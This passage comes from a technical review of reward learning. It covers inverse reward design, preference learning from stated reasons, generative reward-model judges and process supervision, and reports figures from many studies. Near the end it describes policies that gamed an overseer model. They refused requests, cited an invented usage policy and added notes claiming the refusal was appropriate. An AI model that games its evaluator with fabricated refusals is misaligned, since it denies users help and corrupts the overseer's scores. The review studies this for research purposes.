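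If a robot worked out the best behaviour under such a reward and treated it as a demonstration, it would conclude that the designer wanted it to rock in place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model avoids this in principle, because φ̃ describes the behaviour the designer expected from her proxy. But to use this model, the robot would have to know how capable she thought it would be.

The prior alone determines what the robot believes about anything absent from training. An agent that averages over the possible values would detour around the lava only if it considered −5 more than 53% likely, with the remaining probability split evenly between 0 and +5. Most people would put the figure far higher, but the robot can use that judgment only if someone includes it in the prior. Imitative generalization would collect such judgments from people, whereas inverse reward design takes the prior as given.

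Worst-case planning makes the robot less dependent on exact probabilities, but it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar cells that are harmless or valuable. If the cells are harmful, the detour saves 7 points. If they are neutral, it wastes 3, and if they are worth +5 each, it gives up 13. If these three cases are equally likely, caution loses 3 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The problem would probably be worse for a language model, which could end up refusing most requests because almost every conversation contains something unfamiliar.

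There may also be a limit to what any written objective can achieve, however well the agent interprets it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent can stay above a safety threshold V only if the score contains at least

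(1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, v is roughly what it would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the score needs 2.3 billion bits.

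A proxy with 20 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, contains at most 640 bits, and interpreting it cannot add information about what this designer wants. Part of the proof assumes an agent that maximizes average reward under its posterior, but the same limit would apply to a cautious agent that gives each outcome its lowest plausible reward, because that agent also maximizes a fixed score.

However, the theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, whereas inverse reward design assumes that a few weights determine the reward of every outcome. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a reward, and argue that too many bits would still be needed in practice. How well a short proxy can work depends on how much structure human preferences have, which neither paper measures.

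Marklund and colleagues suggest either limiting how hard the agent optimizes or letting it keep learning what the designer wants, partly by asking her. A posterior over rewards suits the second approach because it shows which answers would be most informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to dealing with badly specified objectives.

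## Attaching stated reasons to preferences

A developer who can ask an overseer follow-up questions can also ask why she preferred one output to another. Suppose the owner of the robot arm, who prefers the large red box to the small blue one, adds "because it's larger". Her answer rules out redness as the basis for her preference, as long as the learner can connect the word "larger" to something in its input and the training uses that connection.

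### Swapping what the overseer left out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people mention the features that matter to them and leave out the rest. If the owner prefers a large red box to a small blue one and mentions only size, the method swaps the colours and records that the owner would also prefer a large blue box to a small red one. Nobody has to find or judge this second pair. As with accuracy and length, the original comparison fixes only the sum of the weights on size and redness, say w₁ + w₂ = 2. The new one requires w₁ − w₂ = 2, so the weight on redness must be zero.

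One reason can produce many new pairs. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the overseer mentions one, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five. Peng and colleagues also ask the overseer to compare individual features, such as the colours of the two mushrooms, and fit the Bradley–Terry formula to both those answers and her overall verdicts.

In simulations, the two techniques together learned an accurate reward from the fewest comparisons, and they helped most when only one of the six features mattered. Results were similar with 36 people applying a scoring rule the experimenters had taught them. People who compared every feature took longer than people who compared only whole mushrooms, but a third group that answered the same feature questions and also described what mattered did not take significantly longer. That odd result and the small groups of twelve make the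 findings about effort weak. The comparisons were random, so no spurious feature consistently accompanied the preferred mushrooms. The experiments show that a learner with reasons needs fewer comparisons, but they do not test whether it does better out of distribution.

An overseer may also leave out something she cares about. In the rice example, she gives readability a weight of 1 and an invented source a weight of −3. Suppose one answer has a real source and a readability of 5, and another has an invented source and a readability of 1. She prefers the first, by 5 to −2, and explains only that the second one's source is made up. If the readability scores were swapped, the totals would be 1 and 2, and she would prefer the answer with the invented source, but the method would record the opposite verdict.

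Swapping also requires a list of features that can be swapped. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard with text, where nobody can swap the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a related method for robots that learn from demonstrations. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and picks out the parts of the robot's state that matter, here the positions of the laptop and the end of the arm. A loss then penalizes the reward model if its score depends on anything else. This avoids swapping, but someone still has to describe the state as a list of named parts.

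### A reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, which Hwang and colleagues published in March 2026, does without the list. A network turns each trajectory τ, a record of what the robot observed and did, into a list of numbers φ(τ). A language model turns the description of the task into another list, θ, and the reason into a third, ψ. All three have the same length, so each is a direction in the same space. The score of a trajectory is

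r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ.

The language model stays fixed, and training changes only the network that computes φ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The score splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. For a pair in which the overseer prefers A to B, training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- reason loss: −log σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B))
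- equality loss: (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²
- ratio loss: max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α)

The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied only to r∥, the part of the score along the reason. The equality loss keeps the rest of the score from favouring either trajectory. The rest can still be large if it is about equal for both trajectories, as a reward for picking up any box would be. The ratio loss applies when r∥ makes up more than a share α of the total, which prevents the whole score from collapsing into the reason's direction.

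Suppose ψ is (1, 0) and θ is (1, 1), and the network gives the large red box (1, 2) and the small blue box (0, 0). The red box leads by 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, so an ordinary reward model has little left to learn. But only 1 of those 3 points lies along the reason, so the reason loss uses a probability of 0.73, and the equality loss is 4. Both losses push the network towards something like (3, 0) for the red box. This matters at test time if the second number was tracking redness, because before the change a small red box would have scored 2 and a large blue one only 1.

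The equality loss makes nearly the same assumption as swapping, that nothing outside the stated reason affected the choice. Hwang and colleagues also built a looser version, which replaces it with

−log σ([r∥(A) − r∥(B)] − [r⊥(A) − r⊥(B)])

plus the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the whole score. Other features can then affect the preference, but the stated reason should account for more of it.

### Testing with the colours swapped

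In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in Place and Push. The test reverses the colours. A program generated 1,000 comparisons per task and attached the same reason, "the cube is larger", to every one.

All the models compute the score with the same formula and differ only in what they train on. Two use verdicts alone, one for a single task and the other for all tasks together. A third adds the reasons as a plain extra loss, which trains φ · ψ to be higher for the preferred trajectory. The table gives the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly after the swap, averaged over three runs.

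| Training | Pick (two tasks) | Place (two tasks) | Pick (four tasks) | Pull (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, single task | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.867 |
| Verdicts, all tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.907 |
| Reasons as a plain extra loss | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.867 |

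With two tasks, the plain extra loss used the same reasons as ReCouPLe but raised accuracy on Pick by only 0.02, so the way the reasons entered the loss mattered. The plain loss makes the reason's direction predict the verdict, but the model can still use colour.

The ablation supports this explanation. Without the equality loss, ReCouPLe's average accuracy over the two tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.71 averaged by the model trained only on verdicts for both tasks. Also removing the ratio loss made no further difference. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the equality loss, which stops other features from explaining the preference.

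The results with four tasks are less impressive. The strict version averaged 0.878 across the tasks, compared with 0.864 for training on verdicts, and it did worse than all three alternatives on Pull. More tasks presumably helped the verdict model by giving it more varied combinations of colour and behaviour.

Reasons made a bigger difference when the models received camera images instead of a list of sizes, colours and positions. With two tasks, both kinds of verdict training scored 0.167 on Pick, which means the models usually chose the cube with the familiar colour. The plain extra loss scored 0.290 and the strict version 0.707. With four tasks, verdict training scored 0.533, the plain loss 0.807 and ReCouPLe 0.960. Even the plain loss, which uses reasons crudely, helped considerably here.

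It is less clear how much the words themselves contributed. The task descriptions already mentioned the larger cube, so every model had that information. The reason added a single direction that had to explain the preferences in every task. A direction that tracked redness would work for Pick but fail for Place, where the larger cube was blue. Attaching a meaningless phrase to every comparison might therefore have helped too, by indicating that the tasks shared a criterion. Shuffling the reasons could not test this because they were all the same, and Hwang and colleagues do not report a run with a meaningless phrase.

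Hwang and colleagues also tested more varied reasons on two tasks in which a robot pushes a puck, one with a wall in the way and one without. The background colour matched the verdict during training and was reversed afterwards. Programs supplied the reasons, such as "pushes puck closer to goal", with four possible reasons for one task and five for the other. Training on verdicts scored 0.367 and 0.227 on the two tasks, the strict version scored 0.713 and 0.760, and the looser version scored 0.793 and 0.900. The looser version, which had barely helped with the cubes, now did best. Hwang and colleagues recommend it when many different reasons are at work, but a developer may not know whether they are before testing on unfamiliar examples.

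### New tasks and missing reasons

Stated reasons can also help a reward model transfer to a new task. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it over a wall, then tested them on picking up and placing the puck with no wall. Verdict training scored 0.547, hardly better than chance, and the plain extra loss scored 0.553. The strict version reached 0.663 and the looser one 0.627. However, the strict version was less accurate than verdict training on one of the original tasks, pushing past the wall, at 0.843 compared with 0.893.

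ReCouPLe does not need a reason for every comparison. The strict version still scored 0.783 on Pick when only a quarter of the cube comparisons had reasons. Reasons could also replace some comparisons. With 200 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe scored 0.733 on Pick, more than the 0.693 for verdict training with 2,000. On Place, it scored 0.747 with 200, slightly less than the 0.767 for verdict training with 2,000.

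All of these reasons came from programs that knew the true reward. In the puck tasks, the program calculated how much each part of the reward had contributed to the preferred trajectory's lead, then usually named one of the parts that had contributed more. If two parts had contributed 2 points and 0 points, it would have named the first 88% of the time. Varying the wording did no harm, and sixteen paraphrases of "the cube is larger" raised the accuracy on Pick from 0.820 to 0.867. But a person might give a vague reason, or one that had nothing to do with her choice, and the equality loss would then suppress the features she cared about.

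### Learning to predict the reason

A model can also learn from reasons by predicting them. In 2021, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to do this while learning from rewards instead of comparisons. In their test with objects that are odd in colour, shape and texture at once, agents without explanations mostly relied on colour. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about a single feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

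In this case a plain extra loss was enough, probably because the explanations varied with the feature. Shapes and colours appeared in different combinations from one episode to the next, so an agent could not predict the shape named in an explanation from colour and had to represent shape itself. By contrast, "The cube is larger" was the same for every comparison, so a model could have predicted it without using any information about the cubes.

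Explanations also helped agents learn tasks that they did not learn from reward alone. In a three-dimensional room, agents had to find the one object that differed from the others in some respect. Those that predicted explanations succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the other agents stayed near chance.

In a harder task, only one feature earned a reward in each episode, and the agent had to discover which. In each of three practice trials, it could change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing the odd one out earned a reward. In a fourth trial, it could not change any object, and the reward was ten times as large. Only the agents trained with explanations learned to experiment in the first three trials and use the results in the fourth.

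These gains do not come from extra text or extra training signal. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms did not help, and neither did giving the agents explanations to read instead of predict. Training the agents to reconstruct what they saw provides far more information, but it did not produce the same gains either. However, a program wrote all the explanations, and they were always correct.

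In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons from people, who compared paths for a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model has two outputs that share their first layer, one for the reward and one for the probability of each reason. They then trained a policy on an ordinary reward for reaching the goal plus the learned reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

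At a weight of 0.1, predicting the reasons raised the share of successful trips from 66.7% to 73.3%. Three annotators who did not know which policy was which also preferred the resulting policy's paths, with a preference rate of 65% compared with 33%. But a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards, without any reasons, raised success to 75.0% and the preference rate to 68%. At a weight of 0.2, that penalty alone had the best success rate, 81.7%, and adding reasons reduced success to 73.3%, although the vehicle kept slightly further from obstacles. Predicting reasons may therefore have helped mainly by keeping a model with little data from overfitting. This design does not make the reward depend on the features named in the reasons.

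### What human reasons cost and contribute

Better evidence on human reasons comes from text classification, where people give a label instead of a preference and highlight the words that justify it. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, call the benefit of such highlights "elusive in practice" and find that having a model reproduce them as accurately as possible does not necessarily produce the most accurate labels.

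*ER-Test* (2022) compares several losses that train a model to give more weight to the highlighted words. With the same labelled film reviews, adding highlights did not significantly improve results on new reviews of the same kind. On longer reviews from another dataset, one loss raised accuracy from 89.8% to 95.5%, while another reduced it to 84.5%. The loss that reduced accuracy there was the best on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it raised the score on unfamiliar data from 46 to 55. These figures are averages of three runs that sometimes differed by several points, but like the ReCouPLe results, they show that the form of the loss matters and that ordinary test cases can fail to show the benefit.

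People may not need to explain each case. In *ER-Test*, automatically marking words from a general list of positive and negative terms worked about as well on the longer reviews as using highlights made for each review. Stating a criterion once could be enough when it is as simple as "the review praises the film".

The time needed to collect a reason depends on its form. Labelling a film review took 141 seconds on average, highlighting one that already had a label took 110, and doing both took 263. *ERASER* (2019) reports that medical professionals needed 31 minutes to mark all the evidence in one document, at a cost of about $13. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators spent about 57 seconds on each comparison of chatbot answers. They then watched a replay of their own work and explained each choice aloud, which took about five minutes.

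Time spent collecting reasons could instead be spent collecting more verdicts. *ER-Test* compares 48 hours of labelling, enough for 1,229 new reviews, with 48 hours of labelling and highlighting, enough for 657. On reviews with small edits that change the correct label, the two models got every version of a review right 77.1% and 78.7% of the time, nearly the same. Highlighting reviews that already had labels was more useful when time was short, and half an hour of it helped about as much on unfamiliar reviews as a day of collecting new labels. This may be partly because the new labels came from different annotators, whose judgments at first made the models worse.

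Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, found that extra labeled reports helped more than highlighted passages. They trained models to identify from pathology reports where a cancer began, and added 96,679 highlighted passages as separate training examples. The better of their two models improved from 90.0% to 90.4%, but the same number of additional reports raised it to 90.8%. The test reports were of the same kind as the training reports, and *ER-Test* also suggests little benefit in that case. In addition, a passage detached from its report cannot show a model which parts of the report to ignore.

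*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents that operate computers, required annotators to write down their reasoning with every verdict, partly to discourage snap judgments. He et al. instead recorded each verdict before asking for an explanation, so that explaining a choice could not change it. They gave language models up to eight of a person's past comparisons and had them predict that person's other verdicts. Adding the person's spoken reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness, where guessing among the three options would score 33%. Adding records of the person's mouse movements and clicks instead of the reasons lowered average accuracy, so extra information about the person was not enough by itself to improve predictions.

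The annotators could have made about five more comparisons in the time it took to speak one reason. But accuracy hardly improved between four examples and eight, so more verdicts might have added little for these models. Averaged over all settings, the predictions were still no better than always guessing the annotator's most common verdict. The test cases were also of the same kind as the examples, and predictions were scored against the annotator's own verdicts, so a prediction that repeated an annotator's mistake was counted as correct.

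## Judges that give reasons before a verdict

He and colleagues' annotators chose first and explained afterwards. A *generative reward model*, by contrast, is a language model that reads a question and two answers and writes an assessment of them before giving its verdict. The usual kind of reward model, a *scalar* reward model, turns an answer directly into a number. On the rice question, a scalar reward model might give answer A 1.3 points and answer B 0.9. A generative one might write that B's article does not seem to exist and conclude that A is better.

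Writing reasons first lets the model check things before it gives a verdict. The developer can also compare those reasons with a person's, although most developers reward only the verdict.

### Rewarding the verdict, or the reasons too

Both kinds of training often use an algorithm called GRPO. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, and each earns a reward. Training then makes an assessment more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

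(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

A judge rewarded only for its verdict gets 1 when it agrees with the overseer and 0 when it disagrees. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the source of the French Revolution example, explains why this works better for mathematics than for judging. An unsound method seldom produces the right number in mathematics, but a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. In one small judge trained with this kind of reward, 44% of the correct verdicts came with flawed critiques.

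Suppose the overseer prefers A because B's source is invented, and the judge writes eight assessments. Two prefer A and mention the source, four prefer A for other reasons, and two prefer B. A developer could multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, or give a correct verdict one point and add a second point if the reasons match the overseer's. The table shows the advantage of each assessment, with reasons scored as 1 or 0.

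| Assessment | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons | Verdict plus a bonus for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, mentions the source (2) | +0.58 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Prefers A for other reasons (4) | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Prefers B (2) | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

Verdict-only training equally encourages all six assessments that favor A. Multiplication discourages right verdicts with the wrong reasons as much as it discourages a wrong verdict, while the bonus neither encourages nor discourages them.

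### Matching a judge's reasons with an annotator's

Both rewards require human reasons for many verdicts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, covering general, scientific, programming and multilingual questions. Three to five people judged each pair, and each person justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could look up facts online but could not use language models.

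*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, used these explanations to measure how many of a person's reasons a judge finds. GPT-5 first split each explanation into separate points, dropping repetition and general remarks. The judge listed its own reasons, most important first, before giving its verdict. Another model then scored from 0 to 1 how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human point, giving no credit for a vague version of the same point.

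A program pairs the judge's reasons with the human points, using each reason and each point at most once, so that the total score is as high as possible. *Rationale consistency* is that total divided by the number of human points, averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the human points are that B's article does not exist and that A links to a real agency page. The reason "A has better sources" might partly match both points, but it can be paired with only one, so it adds at most 0.5 to the score for that comparison.

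In one of the study's examples, a user wanted advertisements for something called "Tips" with a limit of 100. The annotator criticized response A for, among other things, leaving out the name and exceeding 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose response B. o3's explanation included a character count, mentioned the missing name, and matched three of the annotator's four points. o3-mini's explanation listed B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and matched none of the four.

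The Qwen team calls this pattern, in which a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, "deceptive alignment". That phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, which is not happening here.

The best of the 19 models in the study had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. That is hard to interpret without knowing what a second person would score, since two careful annotators can notice different faults in the same answer. The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores, and the ranking of judges was similar (a correlation of 0.85) on creative-writing comparisons by a different group of annotators.

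For training, the team used a score called average precision, which also depends on the order of the reasons. At each reason in the judge's list that matches a human point, it takes the share of reasons so far that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points. If there are two human points and the judge matches them with its first and third reasons, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the judge matches them with its third and fourth, the score is 0.42. The final reward is this score if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

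### What changed when the reasons counted

The Qwen team trained judges from two base models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters. The experiment's two arms used the same pipeline and differed only in the reward. Judges in both arms gave reasons before their verdicts.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two benchmarks, 14B judge (%) | – | 76.8 | 82.9 |
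| Average of two benchmarks, 30B judge (%) | – | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing by other annotators | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Creative-writing score of a policy trained with the 30B judge (%) | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The two arms earned nearly identical verdict rewards throughout training, so they learned to predict the annotators' verdicts about equally well. They differed only on other data, as one would expect if they had learned different rules for reaching those verdicts.

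Both benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, mostly test whether a judge can pick the correct answer from two, so a judge cannot gain by copying the annotators' mistakes. The improvement was larger on JudgeBench (9.1 points for the smaller judge and 6.3 for the larger) than on RM-Bench (3.1 and 2.2). It also varied by subject, with the larger judge rising from 76.2% to 95.2% on JudgeBench's programming questions but staying at 82.1% on its mathematics questions.

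Verdict-only training made the judge's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, whereas with the combined reward it fell to almost zero. According to the team, the judge stops checking evidence because checking takes effort and hardly affects a reward that depends only on the verdict.

On creative writing, most of the benefit came from preventing this decline. The judge trained with both rewards scored 0.085 higher than the verdict-only judge, but only 0.014 higher than the model before training. On HelpSteer3, its gain over the model before training was 0.12. So the judge became much better at giving the reasons HelpSteer3's annotators would give, but only slightly better at giving the reasons other people would give in a new domain.

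The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that did not follow from its reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict.

### Comparing the main criticisms

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, published a month earlier, uses the bonus design. A language model picks out the main criticisms in the human's and the judge's critiques and scores their overlap. This F1 score falls if the judge misses criticisms the human made or adds ones the human did not make. A judge with a correct verdict earns the bonus if the score is above 0.5.

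The human critique seems to give the grader information it otherwise lacks. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled sound or flawed, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique without a human one for reference, and 86% of the time when it measured the critique's overlap with a human one.

The training data contained 164,000 pairs, but only those from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. Giving the bonus only on those pairs worked worse than ignoring the critiques, perhaps because the judge received inconsistent rewards. The researchers instead trained another model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed.

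With the same data and settings, adding this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the scores in its columns average 63.4%.) The judge improved on all seven, by 2.6 points on HelpSteer3 and by an average of 1.7 on the other six. The smallest gain, 0.4 points, was on a creative-writing benchmark. The Qwen team also found improvements, and theirs were larger.

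The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. Four language models compared the two policies' answers and preferred those from the policy trained with the critique-based judge 52.3% of the time, against 39.4% for the other policy's. The answers from the critique-trained policy were shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result.

### Do written reasons beat a bare score?

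These studies compare two judges that both generate text. A developer may also want to know whether to use a generative reward model at all, since it costs far more to run.

In an influential early study, *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared judges built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their main judge wrote its own reasons, and training favoured reasons that led to the right verdict over those that led to the wrong one. On general questions like those in training, it scored 73.9%, about the same as the scalar reward models. On RewardBench, a different set of comparisons, it scored 81.9%. A judge trained to give its verdict without writing anything scored 78.9% on RewardBench, also more than the scalar reward models.

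That three-point lead may not have come from reasoning alone, because the score for the judge that wrote reasons was a majority vote over 32 assessments, and voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. The lead was much larger when the training data covered mathematics, code and logic. Scalar reward models did slightly better on familiar pairs, at about 94% compared with 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning problems, the standard scalar model scored below chance, the judge that answered directly scored 70.8%, and the judge that wrote reasons scored 87.2%. Voting added about five points there, far less than the 16.4-point gap between the two judges.

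None of this used human reasons, so the judge cannot have learned them. Mahan and colleagues also showed a model the correct verdict and asked for reasons to support it. A judge trained on those reasons did well on familiar pairs but did worse on RewardBench than the model had before training.

*GRAM* (2025) reports a similar split, with the scalar model ahead on familiar data and the generative one ahead on RewardBench.

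The comparison in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is less favourable to generative judges. Its scalar reward models started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its generative ones started from a related 49-billion-parameter model built for reasoning, because training the Llama model to write critiques had not worked. The best generative judge beat the best scalar model by 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench, but used more than a hundred times as much computation per judgment. When both kinds were trained on the same English data, they practically tied on JudgeBench, at 73.4% and 73.7%.

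RM-Bench also has hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, so a judge that relies on these spurious features will tend to choose it. With the same multilingual training data, the scalar model got 80.0% of these pairs right and the generative judge got 75.1%. With the English data, the scores were 71.1% and 72.1%. Writing a critique did not reliably make the judge less biased by style, and the choice of training data mattered more.

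*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a larger set of published scores that generative judges "fail to consistently surpass scalars". The best scalar model in its table averages 78.8% over three benchmarks, and the best judge in its generative class averages 77.7%. But most judges in that class are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, that were not trained specifically for judging. The table lists trained reasoning judges separately, and several with 32 billion parameters average over 81%, although one with 7 billion averages only 64.3%. The table is evidence against assuming that a written critique always helps, but it can't show how much a critique helps when everything else is equal, because the models also differ in size, starting point and training data.

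Jiao and colleagues' judge works in two turns. It first picks a few criteria from a list of nine and notes possible problems, then rereads the answers with those problems in mind. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2%, even though the training reward depended only on the verdict and the format. The judge scored up to 2.8 points lower when the second turn gave only a generic instruction to look again, so it helps to point the judge to specific problems. More writing is not always better, since three or four turns did worse than two.

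### Using the judge to train a policy

A judge that ranks fixed answers well can still be a poor guide for training, as Malik and colleagues found with scalar reward models. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same small Llama model on the same labels. The generative model ranked answers much better, but it was only marginally better when its preferences served as scores in reinforcement learning.

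In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that judges that agree with an overseer more often can train policies that the overseer rates lower. Their overseer was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts, some by reasoning first and others by answering directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the overseer more often on human-written stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered directly trained policies that the overseer rated higher.

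In one setting, the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with a direct judge peaked at 961. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the direct judges by imitating correct verdicts, so the difference might come from the training method rather than the reasoning.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their overseer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons before it scores an answer from 0 to 9. Policies trained with direct judges overoptimized in the familiar way. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high scores from the overseer, even when the reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters and the direct judge had 14 billion.

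Access to the overseer's reasoning probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Raychev and colleagues' overseer gave only verdicts, so their reasoning judges had to come up with their own reasons. Liu and colleagues' judges first learned to reproduce the text that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score. When they left out that step and rewarded only the scores, they found that access to the overseer's reasoning had been essential. They also gave direct judges rubrics written by the overseer, but these judges still failed to produce strong policies, so the judge in this experiment also needed to reason for itself.

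But the successful policies learned to exploit the overseer. They refused the user's request, cited a usage policy they had made up, and added a note saying the refusal was appropriate. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores, although its instructions called for helpful answers and included a rule against attempts to inflate the score. A judge that closely imitates an overseer's reasoning can inherit the overseer's blind spots. Here the policies optimized for the scores the overseer would give, which no longer matched its stated criteria.

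The same trick worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. A policy based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy results in both studies that rewarded human-like reasons also come from Arena-Hard. Nothing suggests that those policies used this trick, but their higher scores are weaker evidence of better writing than they would be if people had judged the answers.

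### Computation, richer labels or the overseer's criteria

A judge that writes reasons before its verdict could do better because it has more computation before deciding, because a written reason contains more information than a bare verdict, or because it has learned the overseer's criteria. A developer who wants the overseer's reasons is looking only for the last of these.

| Comparison | Which judges write first | Extra labels | What could explain a difference |
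|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, writing or direct judges | One of the two | None | Computation, including voting; training method |
| Jiao and colleagues, two turns or other designs | Both | None | Amount and direction of the writing |
| The Qwen team, with or without the reward for reasons | Both | Human reasons | Richer labels or the annotators' criteria |
| Liu and colleagues, with or without the overseer's reasoning | Both | Overseer's reasoning | Richer labels or the overseer's criteria |

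The computation a judge does before its verdict clearly matters for some questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen models with and without reasoning, and those without it generally did worse, even when given rubrics or worked examples. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning helps most in mathematics and code, where a judge has to check steps. It makes little difference when the right choice is obvious, and it can make verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), weaker judges often became much less consistent on hard cases when they had to answer without explaining, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or became slightly more consistent.

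The Qwen team's comparison mostly rules out computation as the explanation, because both judges wrote reasons. The verdict-only judge stopped checking evidence and so may have used its writing less well, though that was a result of the reward. The comparison does not show whether the benefit came from richer labels or from learning the annotator's criteria. An annotator who writes "the article does not exist" states a fact about the answer and also reveals what she cares about. A judge could learn to look for problems that any careful reader would object to, without learning anything particular to her.

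The small gain on other people's creative writing is what we would expect if much of the benefit came from more careful checking. *Judging the Justification* (2026) provides some further evidence for this. It rewards a judge for giving valid reasons that support its verdict, without comparing them with a human explanation. These judges outperformed strong generative baselines in and out of distribution, so a judge can benefit from better reasons even when they aren't the overseer's.

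*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains judges of generated images and brings them closer to the overseer's verdicts, but not to her reasons. A large model sees which image people preferred and writes reasons for that preference. The method keeps only the reasons from which the same model can recover the preference, about 72% of them. A smaller model then learns to write such reasons without seeing the preference. On one benchmark of image generation, this judge scored 64.2%, compared with 57.4% for a judge trained on assessments that the large model wrote without seeing the preferences. The preferences themselves could account for that improvement. The reasons also name a winner on each aspect, so the model could recover the preference from them even if they were poor.

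Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with odd-one-out objects suggests a way to isolate the effect of the criteria. Two groups of annotators could give the same verdicts on the training pairs for different reasons, such as one group judging by sources and the other by clarity. A developer would train one judge on each group's reasons, with equal amounts of text, and test both on pairs where a clear answer cites an invented source. Extra computation and richer labels would help both judges equally. If each judge's verdicts then matched those of its own annotators, the difference between the judges could come only from the criteria in the reasons.

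## Process supervision: judging the steps instead of the answer

An overseer who can see how a system reached its answer can judge the steps as well as the result. Suppose a shop receives six boxes of 12 eggs, and 14 of the eggs arrive broken. Asked how many eggs are whole, a language model writes:

1. The boxes hold 6 × 12 eggs.
2. 6 × 12 = 62.
3. 62 − 14 = 58, so 58 eggs are whole.

The answer is right, because 72 − 14 is also 58. But the model didn't carry a ten in step 2 and borrowed incorrectly in step 3, and the two errors cancel out.

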